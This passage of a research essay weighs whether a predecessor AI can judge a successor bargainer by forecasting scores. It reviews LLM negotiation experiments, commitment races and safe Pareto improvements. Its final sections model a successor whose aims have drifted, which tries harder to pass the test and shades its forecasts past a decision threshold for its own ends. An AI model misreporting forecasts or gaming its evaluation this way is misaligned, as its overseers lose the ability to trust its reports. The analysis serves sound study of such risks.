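If the successor correctly predicts that the counterpart would accept a demand for 60 with probability 0.8, it still has to make the demand. In the negotiation over 100, choosing what to demand takes one line of arithmetic, but experiments show that language models often choose badly even when they have good information. Researchers studying this step have to measure both how accurate a bargainer's beliefs are and how well the bargainer does, and few have done so. Green's comparison of forecasting methods, for instance, recorded whether forecasts were right, but nobody had to use them to bargain.

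### Negotiating programs and people

Computer scientists build programs that negotiate over several issues at once and estimate the counterpart's preferences from its offers. In 2012 and 2013, Tim Baarslag and colleagues measured the accuracy of these estimates and the utility the programs earned, to find which definitions of accuracy best predict performance. The definition matters because not every error affects a choice. A program that overestimates the value of every deal to the counterpart by 10% still ranks the deals correctly, so among deals that are equally good for itself, it can offer the one the counterpart values most. A program with a smaller average error might reverse the order of the counterpart's top two deals and offer the wrong one.

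Accurate beliefs seem to help people too. In 1990, Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie reported that most negotiators initially assumed the other side's interests were directly opposed to their own. Those who judged the other side's priorities more accurately tended to earn more. This is a correlation, and may partly reflect that skilled negotiators are better at both judging priorities and earning more. Experiments that change what bargainers know avoid this problem. Alvin Roth and others ran several, cited in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). They found that telling people more about each other's payoffs changed how they divided the gains, and that it mattered who received the information.

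Accurate beliefs help a bargainer less if it doesn't always act on them. Suppose the counterpart would accept a demand of 60 with probability 0.8, which the successor forecasts correctly and the predecessor puts at 0.6. If both always follow their forecasts, the successor demands 60 and earns 48 on average, while the predecessor demands 50 and earns 45. If each follows its forecast only 60% of the time and otherwise makes the other demand, the successor averages 46.8 and the predecessor 46.2. The successor's advantage falls from 3 to 0.6, even though its forecasts haven't changed. If both follow their forecasts a fraction f of the time, the advantage is 3(2f − 1), which is zero when f is one half.

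### Sellers who knew what buyers wanted

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test with language models. Two copies of a model negotiated the sale of a car, one as buyer and the other as seller. They had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, type of car and warranty. The researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term, then gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, with 100 negotiations in each condition. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so they are well behind the best current systems.

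A list like this should be useful. For example, if the buyer badly wants a luxury interior and the seller barely minds providing one, the seller can offer it in exchange for a higher price. The table gives each side's average utility with Qwen3, on a scale where 0 is the point where that side would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who has the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Negotiations without a deal |
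|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

With Qwen3, giving the list only to the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance because it is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss might be, at only about 1.7 times its standard error. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the seller runs from about −0.095 to 0.007, which leaves little room for a benefit. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

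Counting failed negotiations makes the list look worse for the seller. The averages cover only completed deals (their standard errors are too small to include breakdowns), and more negotiations failed when only the seller had the list. If a breakdown counts as zero, the list lowers the seller's average by about 0.074, or 2.4 standard errors, and the buyer's gain disappears. But the failure rate was noisy. When neither side had a list, 13% of negotiations failed in the first batch and 5% in a second batch of 100.

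The buyer had the same instructions whether or not the seller had a list. An informed seller could therefore have ignored the list and expected to do as well as an uninformed one, so any worse result came from how the seller used the information.

The researchers checked whether the seller did badly because it hadn't taken in the list. They had a language model read each bargainer's private reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side, such as that the buyer wants a lower price. A belief counted as correct if the term was among the other side's five most important and the direction was right. Informed buyers' accuracy was above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. Informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly but was also well above uninformed sellers'. One informed buyer identified the seller's top three priorities before either side had made an offer.

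A bargainer could score well on this measure by repeating the list in its prompt. More importantly, a seller could know the buyer's priorities perfectly and still misjudge which offers the buyer would accept. Nobody asked the models how likely the other side was to accept a particular package. Cosentino and colleagues show that one kind of accurate belief didn't help the bargainer who held it. Accurate forecasts of replies, which the predecessor would be scoring, might have helped more.

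### Concessions with nothing in return

The researchers also looked at individual offers, using two measures. The first is how far a new offer moves towards what the bargainer believes the other side wants. Let Δ be the change in a term since the bargainer's last offer, and let d be +1 if it believes the other side wants more of that term and −1 if it believes the other side wants less. Then

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ),

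over all the terms that come up in its reasoning about the other side. The second measure is the average movement on the K terms that the bargainer itself cares about most:

own gain = (1/K) × sum of (s × Δ),

where s is +1 if it wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

Suppose the seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance, and believes that the buyer wants a low price and fast delivery. Every term is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the seller cuts the price by 0.1 and the delivery time by 0.2 and asks for nothing in return, its concession is 0.3 and its own gain is −0.05. If it instead keeps the price, cuts the delivery time by 0.2 and asks in return for a trade-in allowance that is 0.1 lower, its concession is 0.2 and its own gain is 0.05.

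When the models made concessions, their gain was typically near zero or negative. If only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return. Qwen3 sellers generally leaned towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen3 buyers leaned against what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating in both roles.

A negative own gain isn't a mistake in itself. A seller who opens with a very high price and comes down slowly will have a negative own gain at nearly every step, but may still get an excellent deal. The final agreements are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different car types, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred car type or interior got about the same price as sellers who got their way, with an average difference of less than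 $1,000.

In 123 negotiations over sedans, the best predictor of the final price was the first price anyone proposed. The final price followed it closely and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. If a successor bargains like this, its results may depend more on who names a price first than on what it knows about the counterpart.

To encourage proper trades, the researchers had both sides plan every offer by naming something to concede and something to demand in return, then combining them into a package. When both sides had lists, planning raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and made the deals no more efficient. The seller's utility rose slightly, from 0.440 to 0.463, and the buyer's fell from 0.725 to 0.696. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the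 allowance went back to $5,000, which undid the buyer's trade even though each offer was sensible by itself.

Information improved the deals as a whole. Without the plan, giving both sides lists reduced the average distance from an efficient deal (one that neither side could improve on without hurting the other) from 0.084 to 0.053, a drop of about 3.6 standard errors. So accurate beliefs created value, but the side that held them didn't reliably get that value.

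The prompts may be partly responsible. They told informed bargainers to use the other side's needs as leverage and never to give anything away for free, but they also stressed the importance of reaching a deal and, after fifteen turns, urged both sides to converge. A model that follows the instructions to reach a deal more readily than the instructions to bargain hard will look like a poor strategist, when it may have been trying to reach agreement.

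### From a belief to an action

Bargaining over ten terms is complicated, so a model might know what the other side wants without being able to work out a good offer. But models also fail in games with only two actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025 whose internal workings researchers can examine.

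In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The model sees the payoffs and all past choices, but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of choosing A. The researchers measured the model's beliefs about that probability in two ways. For the verbal probe, they asked the model for its estimate. For the internal probe, they used a linear formula to calculate an estimate from the numbers inside the model just before it chose. They fitted the formula to thousands of games in which they knew the true probability, then tested it on new games. They used similar methods in a version of poker, where the hidden fact is an opponent's card, and in The Chameleon, a party game in which one player tries to hide that they don't know a secret word.

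The internal probe was more accurate than the verbal probe in four of five tasks. The exception was guessing the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder internal probe. A predecessor that scores stated forecasts could therefore underrate a successor's judgment of counterparts, because the successor may have information that its forecasts don't express. The predecessor can't easily switch to internal probes, since it would need access to the successor's internals and a large set of similar cases with known answers, which doesn't exist for major bargains.

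The comparison also favours the internal probe, which learned from thousands of correct answers while the model had to answer without any feedback. To test whether the probe was doing the inference itself, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the raw record of the game. This formula was almost as good as the internal probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose A. But it did no better than chance at two harder tasks, finding the game's equilibrium and identifying which of two types the opponent was. The internal probe did better than chance at both, so the model had probably done some of that inference.

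These beliefs became less reliable as games went on. Suppose one type of opponent chooses A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent chooses A, the odds for the second type should be multiplied by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. In early rounds, Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount. Later they changed too little, and by round 10 the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. A predecessor that tested forecasts only in short negotiations could miss this decline.

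Sobotka and colleagues then tested how well the models acted on what they had inferred. In 1,000 two-action games with random payoffs, they compared each model's expected payoff with what it would have earned from the best reply to its internal belief. The best reply did better in about 95% of games. This figure overstates the problem, because the researchers calculated each model's expected payoff from its probabilities of choosing A and B. A model that chooses the better action 99% of the time earns slightly less than if it always chose it, and that game counts towards the 95%.

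Llama lost much more by failing to act on its beliefs than by having imperfect ones. It achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Best replies to its internal beliefs would have captured 96.2% of the remainder, adding 63 percentage points for a total of about 97.5%. Perfect beliefs would have added only another 2.5 points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they looked only at each model's most likely action, and when they used stated beliefs instead of internal ones.

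Rough beliefs were good enough in these games because there were only two actions to choose between, so a belief only had to be on the right side of a threshold. The same can be true of a choice between demands of 50 and 60. Finding the best reply also didn't take much insight from the model. The raw record predicts the opponent's strategy almost as well as the internal probe does, so a simple program that counted past actions and calculated the best reply would probably have beaten all three models.

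Part of the problem was a bias towards certain letters. Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. A bias like this has nothing to do with the opponent, so scoring forecasts about the opponent wouldn't reveal it.

The researchers also altered the models' internal states to match a different belief about the opponent, then checked whether the models' choices moved towards those they made when that belief was true. This happened in about 70% of trials of the simple game, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the poker game, it happened at about the chance rate for gpt-oss. Writing the belief into the prompt had a stronger effect on the models' choices, but it didn't consistently increase their payoffs.

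Models sometimes played better when their predictions were less accurate. In one set of experiments, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers made its type progressively harder to infer. In the hardest version, the models had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs to infer the type, and their beliefs about it were sometimes close to random. Yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, both more often than in the easier versions. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded to the opponent's past actions without working out its type. If so, a successor could fail a test of whether it can identify its counterpart's type and still know how to respond.

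### What newer models do with information

In simple games, newer models are better at acting on their beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out between August 2025 and March 2026. Because outsiders can't see these models' internals, the researchers could only use the beliefs the models stated. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every task and were mostly free of the bias towards particular letters.

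The payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason in writing first. Playing the best reply to its stated beliefs would have increased its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. The gap between its beliefs and its choices therefore partly returned with just one extra action, and real negotiations can involve thousands of possible packages.

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, and the very recent GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They varied what each side knew about the other but didn't measure beliefs. Their results therefore show what models do with accurate information, but are only indirect evidence of whether better predictors get better deals.

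In one experiment, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value bargained over a price. With a limit of two messages, one side named a price and the other accepted or refused. The researchers compared sellers who knew the buyer's exact value with sellers who knew only that a profitable deal was possible. When the seller went first, the exact value raised its average gain in all ten models. When the buyer went first, it left the seller's gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. (The buyers facing informed sellers also knew less than the other buyers, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

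The order of play determines whether the seller can use what it knows about the buyer. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80. A seller that names the price can ask for 79 if it knows the buyer's value, and otherwise has to guess. A seller that can only accept or refuse an offer of 45 just needs to know its own cost. Knowing the buyer's value might hurt the seller if it leads the seller to refuse an offer that seems unfair.

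When both sides had exact information, GPT-5.1 sellers who went first took 97.3% of the gains in the deals they reached, and those who went second took 0.4%. When both sides knew only that a deal was possible, the shares were 68.8% and 27.4%. With exact information and six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers took 74.5% when they went first and 32.6% when they went second, but Grok 4.7 sellers who went first still took 98.7% with six messages.

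The newer models were also less accommodating than the Qwen3 car sellers. In another experiment, two sides traded goods, knowing either how the other side ranked them or exactly how much it valued them. Some markets gave the second side more opportunity to gain at the first side's expense. In those markets, for GPT-6 Sol, knowing exact values rather than rankings raised the second side's gain by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first side's by 22.5, measured as a share of the maximum total gain. Counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total gain rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation.

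The results varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5 agents used the same information to find better trades, and both sides gained. When agents got exact values instead of rankings, Sonnet's total gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. Sonnet had more room to improve, so this doesn't show that it was the better bargainer.

Whether accurate information raised or lowered the total gain also depended on which models had it and what they were trying to achieve. In markets that favoured the second side, the researchers instructed a third copy of each of four models to propose a trade that would maximise the total gain. Both sides still had to agree. These mediators got close to the maximum when they knew the exact values, whereas self-interested copies negotiating directly achieved a larger total with only rankings than with exact values.

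Exact values were most useful when good trades were hard to find. With ten kinds of goods, all ten models saw an improvement in the best trade that either side proposed, and nine saw an increase in the final total gains. GPT-5.1's total gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Major bargains often involve many issues, so this result may be more relevant to them than the results with two goods. But total gains don't show whether either side would have benefited from being the only one to know more.

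An auction experiment with four of the models comes closer to that question. Three buyers and three sellers submitted prices simultaneously, and everyone knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Giving exact figures only to the sellers increased their share of the gains, while giving them only to the buyers reduced it. But a larger share isn't always a larger gain, because demanding more can prevent a deal. In the main auctions, when everyone knew the exact figures rather than only the rankings, sellers asked for more in every model and buyers offered less in nine of the ten. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64.1% of the available gains with the exact figures, compared with 94.6% with only the rankings.

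Even recent models sometimes acted against their own reasoning. In 270 price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no deal. In 11 of these cases, it had written that it should refuse. One buyer, for whom the item was worth 41.4, accepted a price of 55 while noting that it would lose 13.6. Erdogan and colleagues ran all the models at low reasoning effort, so the models might make fewer such mistakes at higher effort.

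### How strong the link is

None of these experiments scored several systems' forecasts of a counterpart's replies and then checked whether the better forecasters earned more when pursuing the same aims, so the predecessor has no single correlation to use. The evidence suggests that better information usually has some value, but how much of that value a bargainer captures depends heavily on what it has to do next. Knowing the counterpart's exact reservation value can be worth most of the available gains to a bargainer that makes the only offer. In the car negotiations, the confidence interval for the effect of the buyer's list on the buyer's own utility runs from about −0.02 to 0.06. That range allows a small benefit, but one far smaller than the effect in the one-offer negotiations.

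A small lead in forecasting should therefore raise the predecessor's confidence in the successor's bargaining only slightly, unless the predecessor also has evidence that the successor acts well on its forecasts. It can test this separately by giving both systems the same correct probabilities in simulated negotiations and comparing their demands. If both learn that the counterpart would accept 50 with probability 0.9 and 60 with probability 0.8, and they aim only to maximise our side's average payoff, they should demand 60.

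The results might show that the best forecaster shouldn't make the demands. Suppose the successor forecasts correctly 80% of the time but follows its forecasts only 60% of the time, while the predecessor forecasts correctly 60% of the time but follows its forecasts 95% of the time. The successor would earn an average of 46.8 bargaining alone, and the predecessor would earn 45.15. If the predecessor made the demands using the successor's forecasts, it would earn 47.85.

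## When foreseeing the counterpart weakens one's position

Some of the models in those experiments had a lot of information about the other side but failed to use it. A bargainer can also lose by using such information perfectly, if the other side knows it will do so.

In another version of the negotiation over 100, both sides name a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it demanded; otherwise both get 0. Both sides usually demand 50, but the counterpart can bind itself beforehand to take no less than 60, the most it can credibly commit to.

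Suppose the counterpart knows that the successor will foresee this commitment and make the best reply. If the successor asked for 50, the demands would add up to 110 and both sides would get nothing, so it asks for 40. The counterpart gets 60, so it commits every time. The predecessor can't foresee commitments, and counterparts know that it demands 50 regardless. Committing to 60 against the predecessor would earn a counterpart nothing, so it doesn't commit, and the two split the money evenly. The successor therefore gets 10 less than the predecessor, even though it forecasts perfectly.

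Foresight hurts our side here only if it is reliable enough to make committing worthwhile for the counterpart. Suppose our side foresees a commitment with probability f, giving way if it does and demanding 50 if it doesn't. Committing earns the counterpart 60f on average, compared with 50 for not committing, so it commits only if f is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If our side would foresee 80% of commitments, the counterpart doesn't commit, and our side gets 50. If our side would foresee 90%, the counterpart commits, and our side gets 0.9 × 40 = 36 on average. Perfect foresight raises this only to 40.

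The predecessor's test could easily miss this problem. While the predecessor is bargaining, counterparts don't commit, and both it and the successor can correctly forecast that a demand for 50 will succeed. Counterparts start committing only after the successor takes over and they learn how it replies. They will learn sooner if the predecessor announces that it chose the successor for its foresight.

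The successor loses because its demand depends on the commitment and the counterpart knows this. A system that foresaw the commitment would also get 50 if counterparts knew it would demand 50 anyway, so the predecessor's ignorance isn't what protects it.

However, a fixed demand deters only counterparts that take it into account before committing. If the counterpart commits to demanding 60 and our side commits to demanding 50, each regardless of what the other does, both get 0. The table shows what our side gets in each case.

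| Our side's rule | Counterpart commits only if it pays | Counterpart commits to 60 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee the commitment and make the best reply | 40 | 40 |
| Demand 50 regardless | 50 | 0 |

### From Schelling to commitment races

The economist Thomas Schelling made the advantages of binding oneself famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). There is usually a range of deals that both sides would prefer to no deal. For any deal in that range, at least one side would have accepted something worse, and the other side knows it. Schelling thought that logic alone couldn't determine which deal they would reach, but that a side could gain by irreversibly making itself unable to back down.

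In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a 1993 recollection, Schelling quotes his book's central claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He warns in the same passage that freedom may just be freedom to capitulate. The successor has this problem because it is free to choose any reply, and counterparts profit from that freedom.

The game theorist Myerson (2009) writes that Schelling greatly influenced the field, though more as an outsider or critic, and taught through specific examples instead of general theory. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) disputes two of the examples he used to support his approach, arguing that his work on bargaining misrepresents what happened in Cuba and Vietnam. If that is right, the arithmetic of commitment still holds, but those cases are weaker evidence that real adversaries behave accordingly.

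Schelling's idea leads to the commitment race. Kokotajlo adds that which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, not necessarily on clock time. If the successor works out on Monday that the counterpart will commit on Friday, and plans its demand around that, the counterpart has in effect moved first. Better predictions therefore let more counterparts move first against a system that always gives way to the commitments it knows about.

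Reputation usually discourages this kind of exploitation. In Kokotajlo's example, even someone who cares only about consequences won't hand over lunch money to a bully if that would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo argues that reputation may protect advanced AIs less, because they could make devastating commitments by changing their own code, some would be hard to retaliate against, and their threats could be severe enough to outweigh any concern for reputation. A successor might therefore give way in a single large deal even if it stands firm in small, repeated ones.

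### Commitment without binding

The counterpart may not even need a way to bind itself. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) study a leader and a follower who play the same game many times. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and makes the best reply. The most the leader can earn this way is the Stackelberg value. In their version, the follower can't see the leader's strategy before replying, so it makes the best reply to a forecast of it.

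The follower's forecasts have to be calibrated, but only in a fairly weak sense. Across all the rounds in which its forecasts led it to choose a particular action, the follower's average forecast has to approach the leader's average strategy, unless those rounds become a negligible share of the total. The follower also has to stay calibrated over shorter stretches of play.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the leader's long-run average payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value, and that the leader can reach that value even if it doesn't know the follower's payoffs at the start. It tries different strategies, observes the replies, and then sticks with one that is close to the best.

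In the negotiation over 100, the counterpart is the leader, the successor is the follower, and the Stackelberg value is 60. If the successor thinks the counterpart will demand 60 with probability above 0.2, asking for 50 is worth less than 0.8 × 50 = 40, so it asks for 40 instead. Suppose the counterpart has demanded 50 in twenty negotiations, then switches permanently to 60. The successor uses the past frequency of each demand as its forecast. Six negotiations break down before the frequency of 60 passes 0.2 (6/26 is about 0.23), after which the successor asks for 40. The counterpart loses 300 in the breakdowns, but it then earns an extra 10 each time and recovers the loss in thirty negotiations.

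Calibration also limits how much a leader can exploit a follower. Earlier studies found that when followers use certain other learning methods, a leader can create patterns that lead them into bad choices and earn much more than the Stackelberg value. This can't work indefinitely against a calibrated follower. The theorems concern long series of games, so they don't directly apply to a major one-time bargain.

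### Choosing a rule before learning about the counterpart

The successor could avoid being exploited by choosing the rule that would have looked best before it learned anything about this counterpart, then following it. Decision theorists call this updatelessness. An updateless successor can still study the counterpart and predict what it will do, and the rule can allow it to act on some of what it learns. But it won't abandon the rule just because another choice now looks better.

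The best rule depends on which counterparts the successor expects to meet. Suppose a share c of them commit to demanding 60 regardless, and the rest commit only if doing so gets them more. If the successor always gives way, everyone commits and it gets 40. If it never gives way, it gets 50(1 − c) on average, which is better when c is below 0.2. An updateless successor that thinks c is 0.1 will therefore choose never giving way over always giving way, because it expects to get 45 on average. It will demand 50 even when it knows that a counterpart has committed to 60, and get nothing from that negotiation.

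Our side can do better by sometimes giving way. If counterparts know that it gives way to a commitment with probability 0.8, committing earns them an average of only 48, so those who respond to incentives still don't commit. Our side gets an average of 32 instead of 0 from those who commit regardless. The table shows its average result over all counterparts.

| Our side's rule | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
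|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give way | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Never give way | 50 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Give way 80% of the time | 50 | 48.2 | 44.6 | 39.2 |

These results hold only if counterparts know the rule and believe the successor will follow it. The rule also makes the successor depend on its starting beliefs, which may be poor. If it thinks c is 0.1 when c is really 0.6, never giving way earns it 20 instead of 40. It could choose a rule that becomes more flexible after enough breakdowns, but then a counterpart could profit by causing breakdowns, as the leader did above.

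Two updateless bargainers can also fail to reach a deal. Suppose each chooses between demanding 60 and 40, and each is initially 70% confident that the other will demand 40. Demanding 60 then has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is more than the 40 from demanding 40, so both demand 60 and get 0. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), accepts that updatelessness seems to prevent commitments that overlook basic contingencies. But each agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the other's, and this can produce incompatible demands.

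### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Giving way 80% of the time is a conditional commitment, because what our side does depends on what the counterpart has done. Such commitments work well when both sides want the same outcome but don't trust each other to help. Bargaining is harder because, as DiGiovanni points out, the two sides may insist on different outcomes, and no change to either outcome would benefit both sides. Our side might promise to accept an even split if the counterpart does, while the counterpart promises to accept 60–40 if our side does.

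A popular answer to this problem is to refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. This works if the counterpart chooses its demand in response to our rule, or if both sides agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect AIs to reason similarly enough to agree on fair demands when they commit under uncertainty. A counterpart that sincerely considers 60 its fair share will keep demanding it, and one negotiation in five will break down even though neither side is trying to exploit the other. The counterpart may also refuse to respond to our rule, for the same reason we refuse to respond to its commitment.

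A shared registry could help by making every commitment binding only after a fixed period, so that the parties have time to notice a clash and withdraw. But the registry would have to prevent them from making immediately binding commitments elsewhere.

### Making breakdowns less costly

Safe Pareto improvements take a different approach, which is to leave everyone's demands alone and reduce the damage when they clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives a formal definition for two players who bargain through computer programs. Let p be the pair of programs they would otherwise have used, U(p) the two players' payoffs, and f a change to the programs. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

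U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p,

and at least one player does strictly better for some p.

Making breakdowns less harmful can encourage higher demands if it is done carelessly. Suppose the two sides agree that if their demands clash, each will get 20 instead of 0. If f is again the probability that our side gives way, the counterpart now expects 60f + 20(1 − f) from committing to 60. This is better than 50 if f is above 0.75, down from 0.83 before the agreement. If our side gives way 80% of the time, it will now face commitments that it used to deter. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes the basic idea as reducing the harm from conflict while committing to bargain as if that harm were unchanged.

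Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) do this with a token game in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Each side writes down a symbolic move, and binding commitments translate the pair of moves into real actions and payments. The designers multiply each side's original payoffs by a positive number and add a constant, which leaves that side's incentives unchanged. If no outcome is worse for either side and some are better, both sides should prefer the token game, even if they disagree about how the original game would have gone.

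In a version of Chicken, for example, Sauerberg and Oesterheld halve every payoff and add 2.5. A crash now gives each driver -2 instead of -9. When one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares still gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. The extra value comes from an action that no rational player would choose in the original game, because it gives that player nothing. But it gives the other player 8, so the two can gain by agreeing to use it and sharing the proceeds.

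The negotiation over 100 has no unused value of this kind, because an agreement already divides the whole amount. Making the 50–50 and 60–40 splits better for one side would make them worse for the other, so those payoffs must stay the same. If multiplying by a number and adding a constant leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, so a breakdown still gives both sides 0.

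Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside party in such cases. Suppose the two sides halve their payoffs and add 30 to each. An even split then gives them 55 each, a 60–40 split gives them 60 and 50, and a breakdown gives them 30 each. When they agree, the outsider contributes 10. When their demands clash, they divide the 100 anyway and pay the outsider 40. The outsider expects to profit if it thinks more than one negotiation in five will end in a clash, and a milder version works if clashes are rarer. The counterpart's incentives are the same as before, because if f is the chance that a demand for 60 succeeds, 60f + 30(1 − f) is better than 55 only when f is above 5/6.

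This requires both sides to make binding commitments before they bargain, and to play the token game as they would have played the original. The outsider may also worry that the two sides secretly plan to agree and collect its 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AIs or the people overseeing them might weaken the other side's incentive to accept a safe Pareto improvement. For instance, a counterpart that expects us to back down may suspect that we would demand more if a breakdown were less harmful. We would then have to show that we are bargaining as we otherwise would have, which is hard to verify.

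Even a successful safe Pareto improvement doesn't strengthen a weak bargaining position. A successor that gives way to every commitment will still give way in the token game and get less than its counterpart.

### Which facts to respond to

A successor that forecasts well may not choose well among these remedies. DiGiovanni argues that competence at single-agent problems, or at problems where everyone wants the same outcome, doesn't imply competence at commitment races. One reason is that the difficulty comes from other agents, so it can grow as they become more capable. DiGiovanni still thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but considers several common arguments for that view overconfident.

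Three successors that perfectly forecast which counterparts have committed, but each follow a different one of the three rules in the table above, would have identical forecasting scores. If one counterpart in ten commits regardless, however, they would average 40, 45 and 48.2. The forecasting score doesn't measure how well a successor decides which facts about the counterpart to respond to, which is part of bargaining judgment.

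A fourth successor could get 49 by giving way only to counterparts that would have committed even if they had expected our side never to give way. But the other counterparts would then have a reason to commit and pretend to be of that kind. Our side can't observe the difference in a negotiation where the counterpart expects that our side might give way.

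## Why accurate predictions do not show what the successor wants

A successor could forecast well, act on its forecasts and handle commitments wisely, and still be a bad choice because it wants something the predecessor doesn't. Suppose both systems believe, correctly, that the counterpart would accept a demand for 50 with probability 0.9 and a demand for 60 with probability 0.7. The predecessor cares only about how much our side gets, so demanding 50 is worth 45 to it and demanding 60 is worth 42. The successor also values a breakdown in negotiations at 20, so demanding 50 is worth 45 + 0.1 × 20 = 47 to it and demanding 60 is worth 42 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. It therefore prefers to demand 60.

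A forecaster can predict the counterpart accurately whatever outcome it wants. The two systems make the same forecasts, so they get the same score under every scoring rule, no matter how many negotiations our side scores.

A successor's choices reveal a little more about what it wants than its predictions do. In this negotiation, a successor demands 60 if it values a breakdown at more than 15. One that values a breakdown at 10 has also drifted, but it demands 50, as the predecessor would. Its drift changes only closer decisions. If the counterpart would accept 60 with probability 0.73, this successor would demand 60 (an expected value of 46.5, against 46 for demanding 50), while the predecessor would still demand 50 (45, against 43.8 for demanding 60).

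### How passing the test changes the odds

Suppose the predecessor thinks its successor is equally likely to have better or unchanged judgment, and equally likely to have kept its aims or drifted from them. A successor with better judgment has an 80% chance of passing the forecasting test, and one with unchanged judgment has a 20% chance.

| Successor | Before the test | Chance of passing | After passing |
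|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgment, aims kept | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Better judgment, aims drifted | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Unchanged judgment, aims kept | 25% | 0.2 | 10% |
| Unchanged judgment, aims drifted | 25% | 0.2 | 10% |

Passing raises the chance of better judgment from 50% to 80%, but the chance that the successor kept its aims stays at 50%. That chance can fall, because a drifted successor may try harder to win the job for its own purposes. If drifted successors with better judgment pass with probability 0.9, the chance of kept aims after a pass falls to 0.25/0.525, or about 48%.

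Knowing that the successor passed is still useful. Suppose the predecessor hands over the bargaining and gains G if the successor has better judgment and has kept its aims, loses L if the successor has drifted, and otherwise neither gains nor loses. Before the test, handing over is worthwhile only if G is more than twice L. After a pass, G only has to be more than 1.25 times L. But even after a pass on a perfect test of judgment, which every better successor passed and every other successor failed, G would still have to be larger than L. Forecasting scores therefore can't reassure a predecessor that fears drift much more than it values better judgment.

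### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

This calculation assumes that successors report what they believe, but a successor with different aims may not do so once our side starts acting on its forecasts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies how to pay experts who care about the decision as well as their score. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

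Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 0.5, and pays the forecaster according to the Brier score. If the forecaster believes the chance is 0.4, reporting just over 0.5 worsens the expected score by only about 0.1² = 0.01. A forecaster who values the rental at more than that, in units of score, gains by exaggerating. Raising a forecast from 0.1 to 0.5 would worsen the expected score by 0.16, so the forecaster is more likely to exaggerate when the belief is close to the threshold. Similarly, the successor that values a breakdown at 20 could report a 0.76 chance that the counterpart accepts 60 when it believes the chance is 0.7. That moves the forecast past our side's threshold of 0.75 and worsens the successor's expected score by 0.0036.

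Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert

proper score − the expert's own benefit from the decision.

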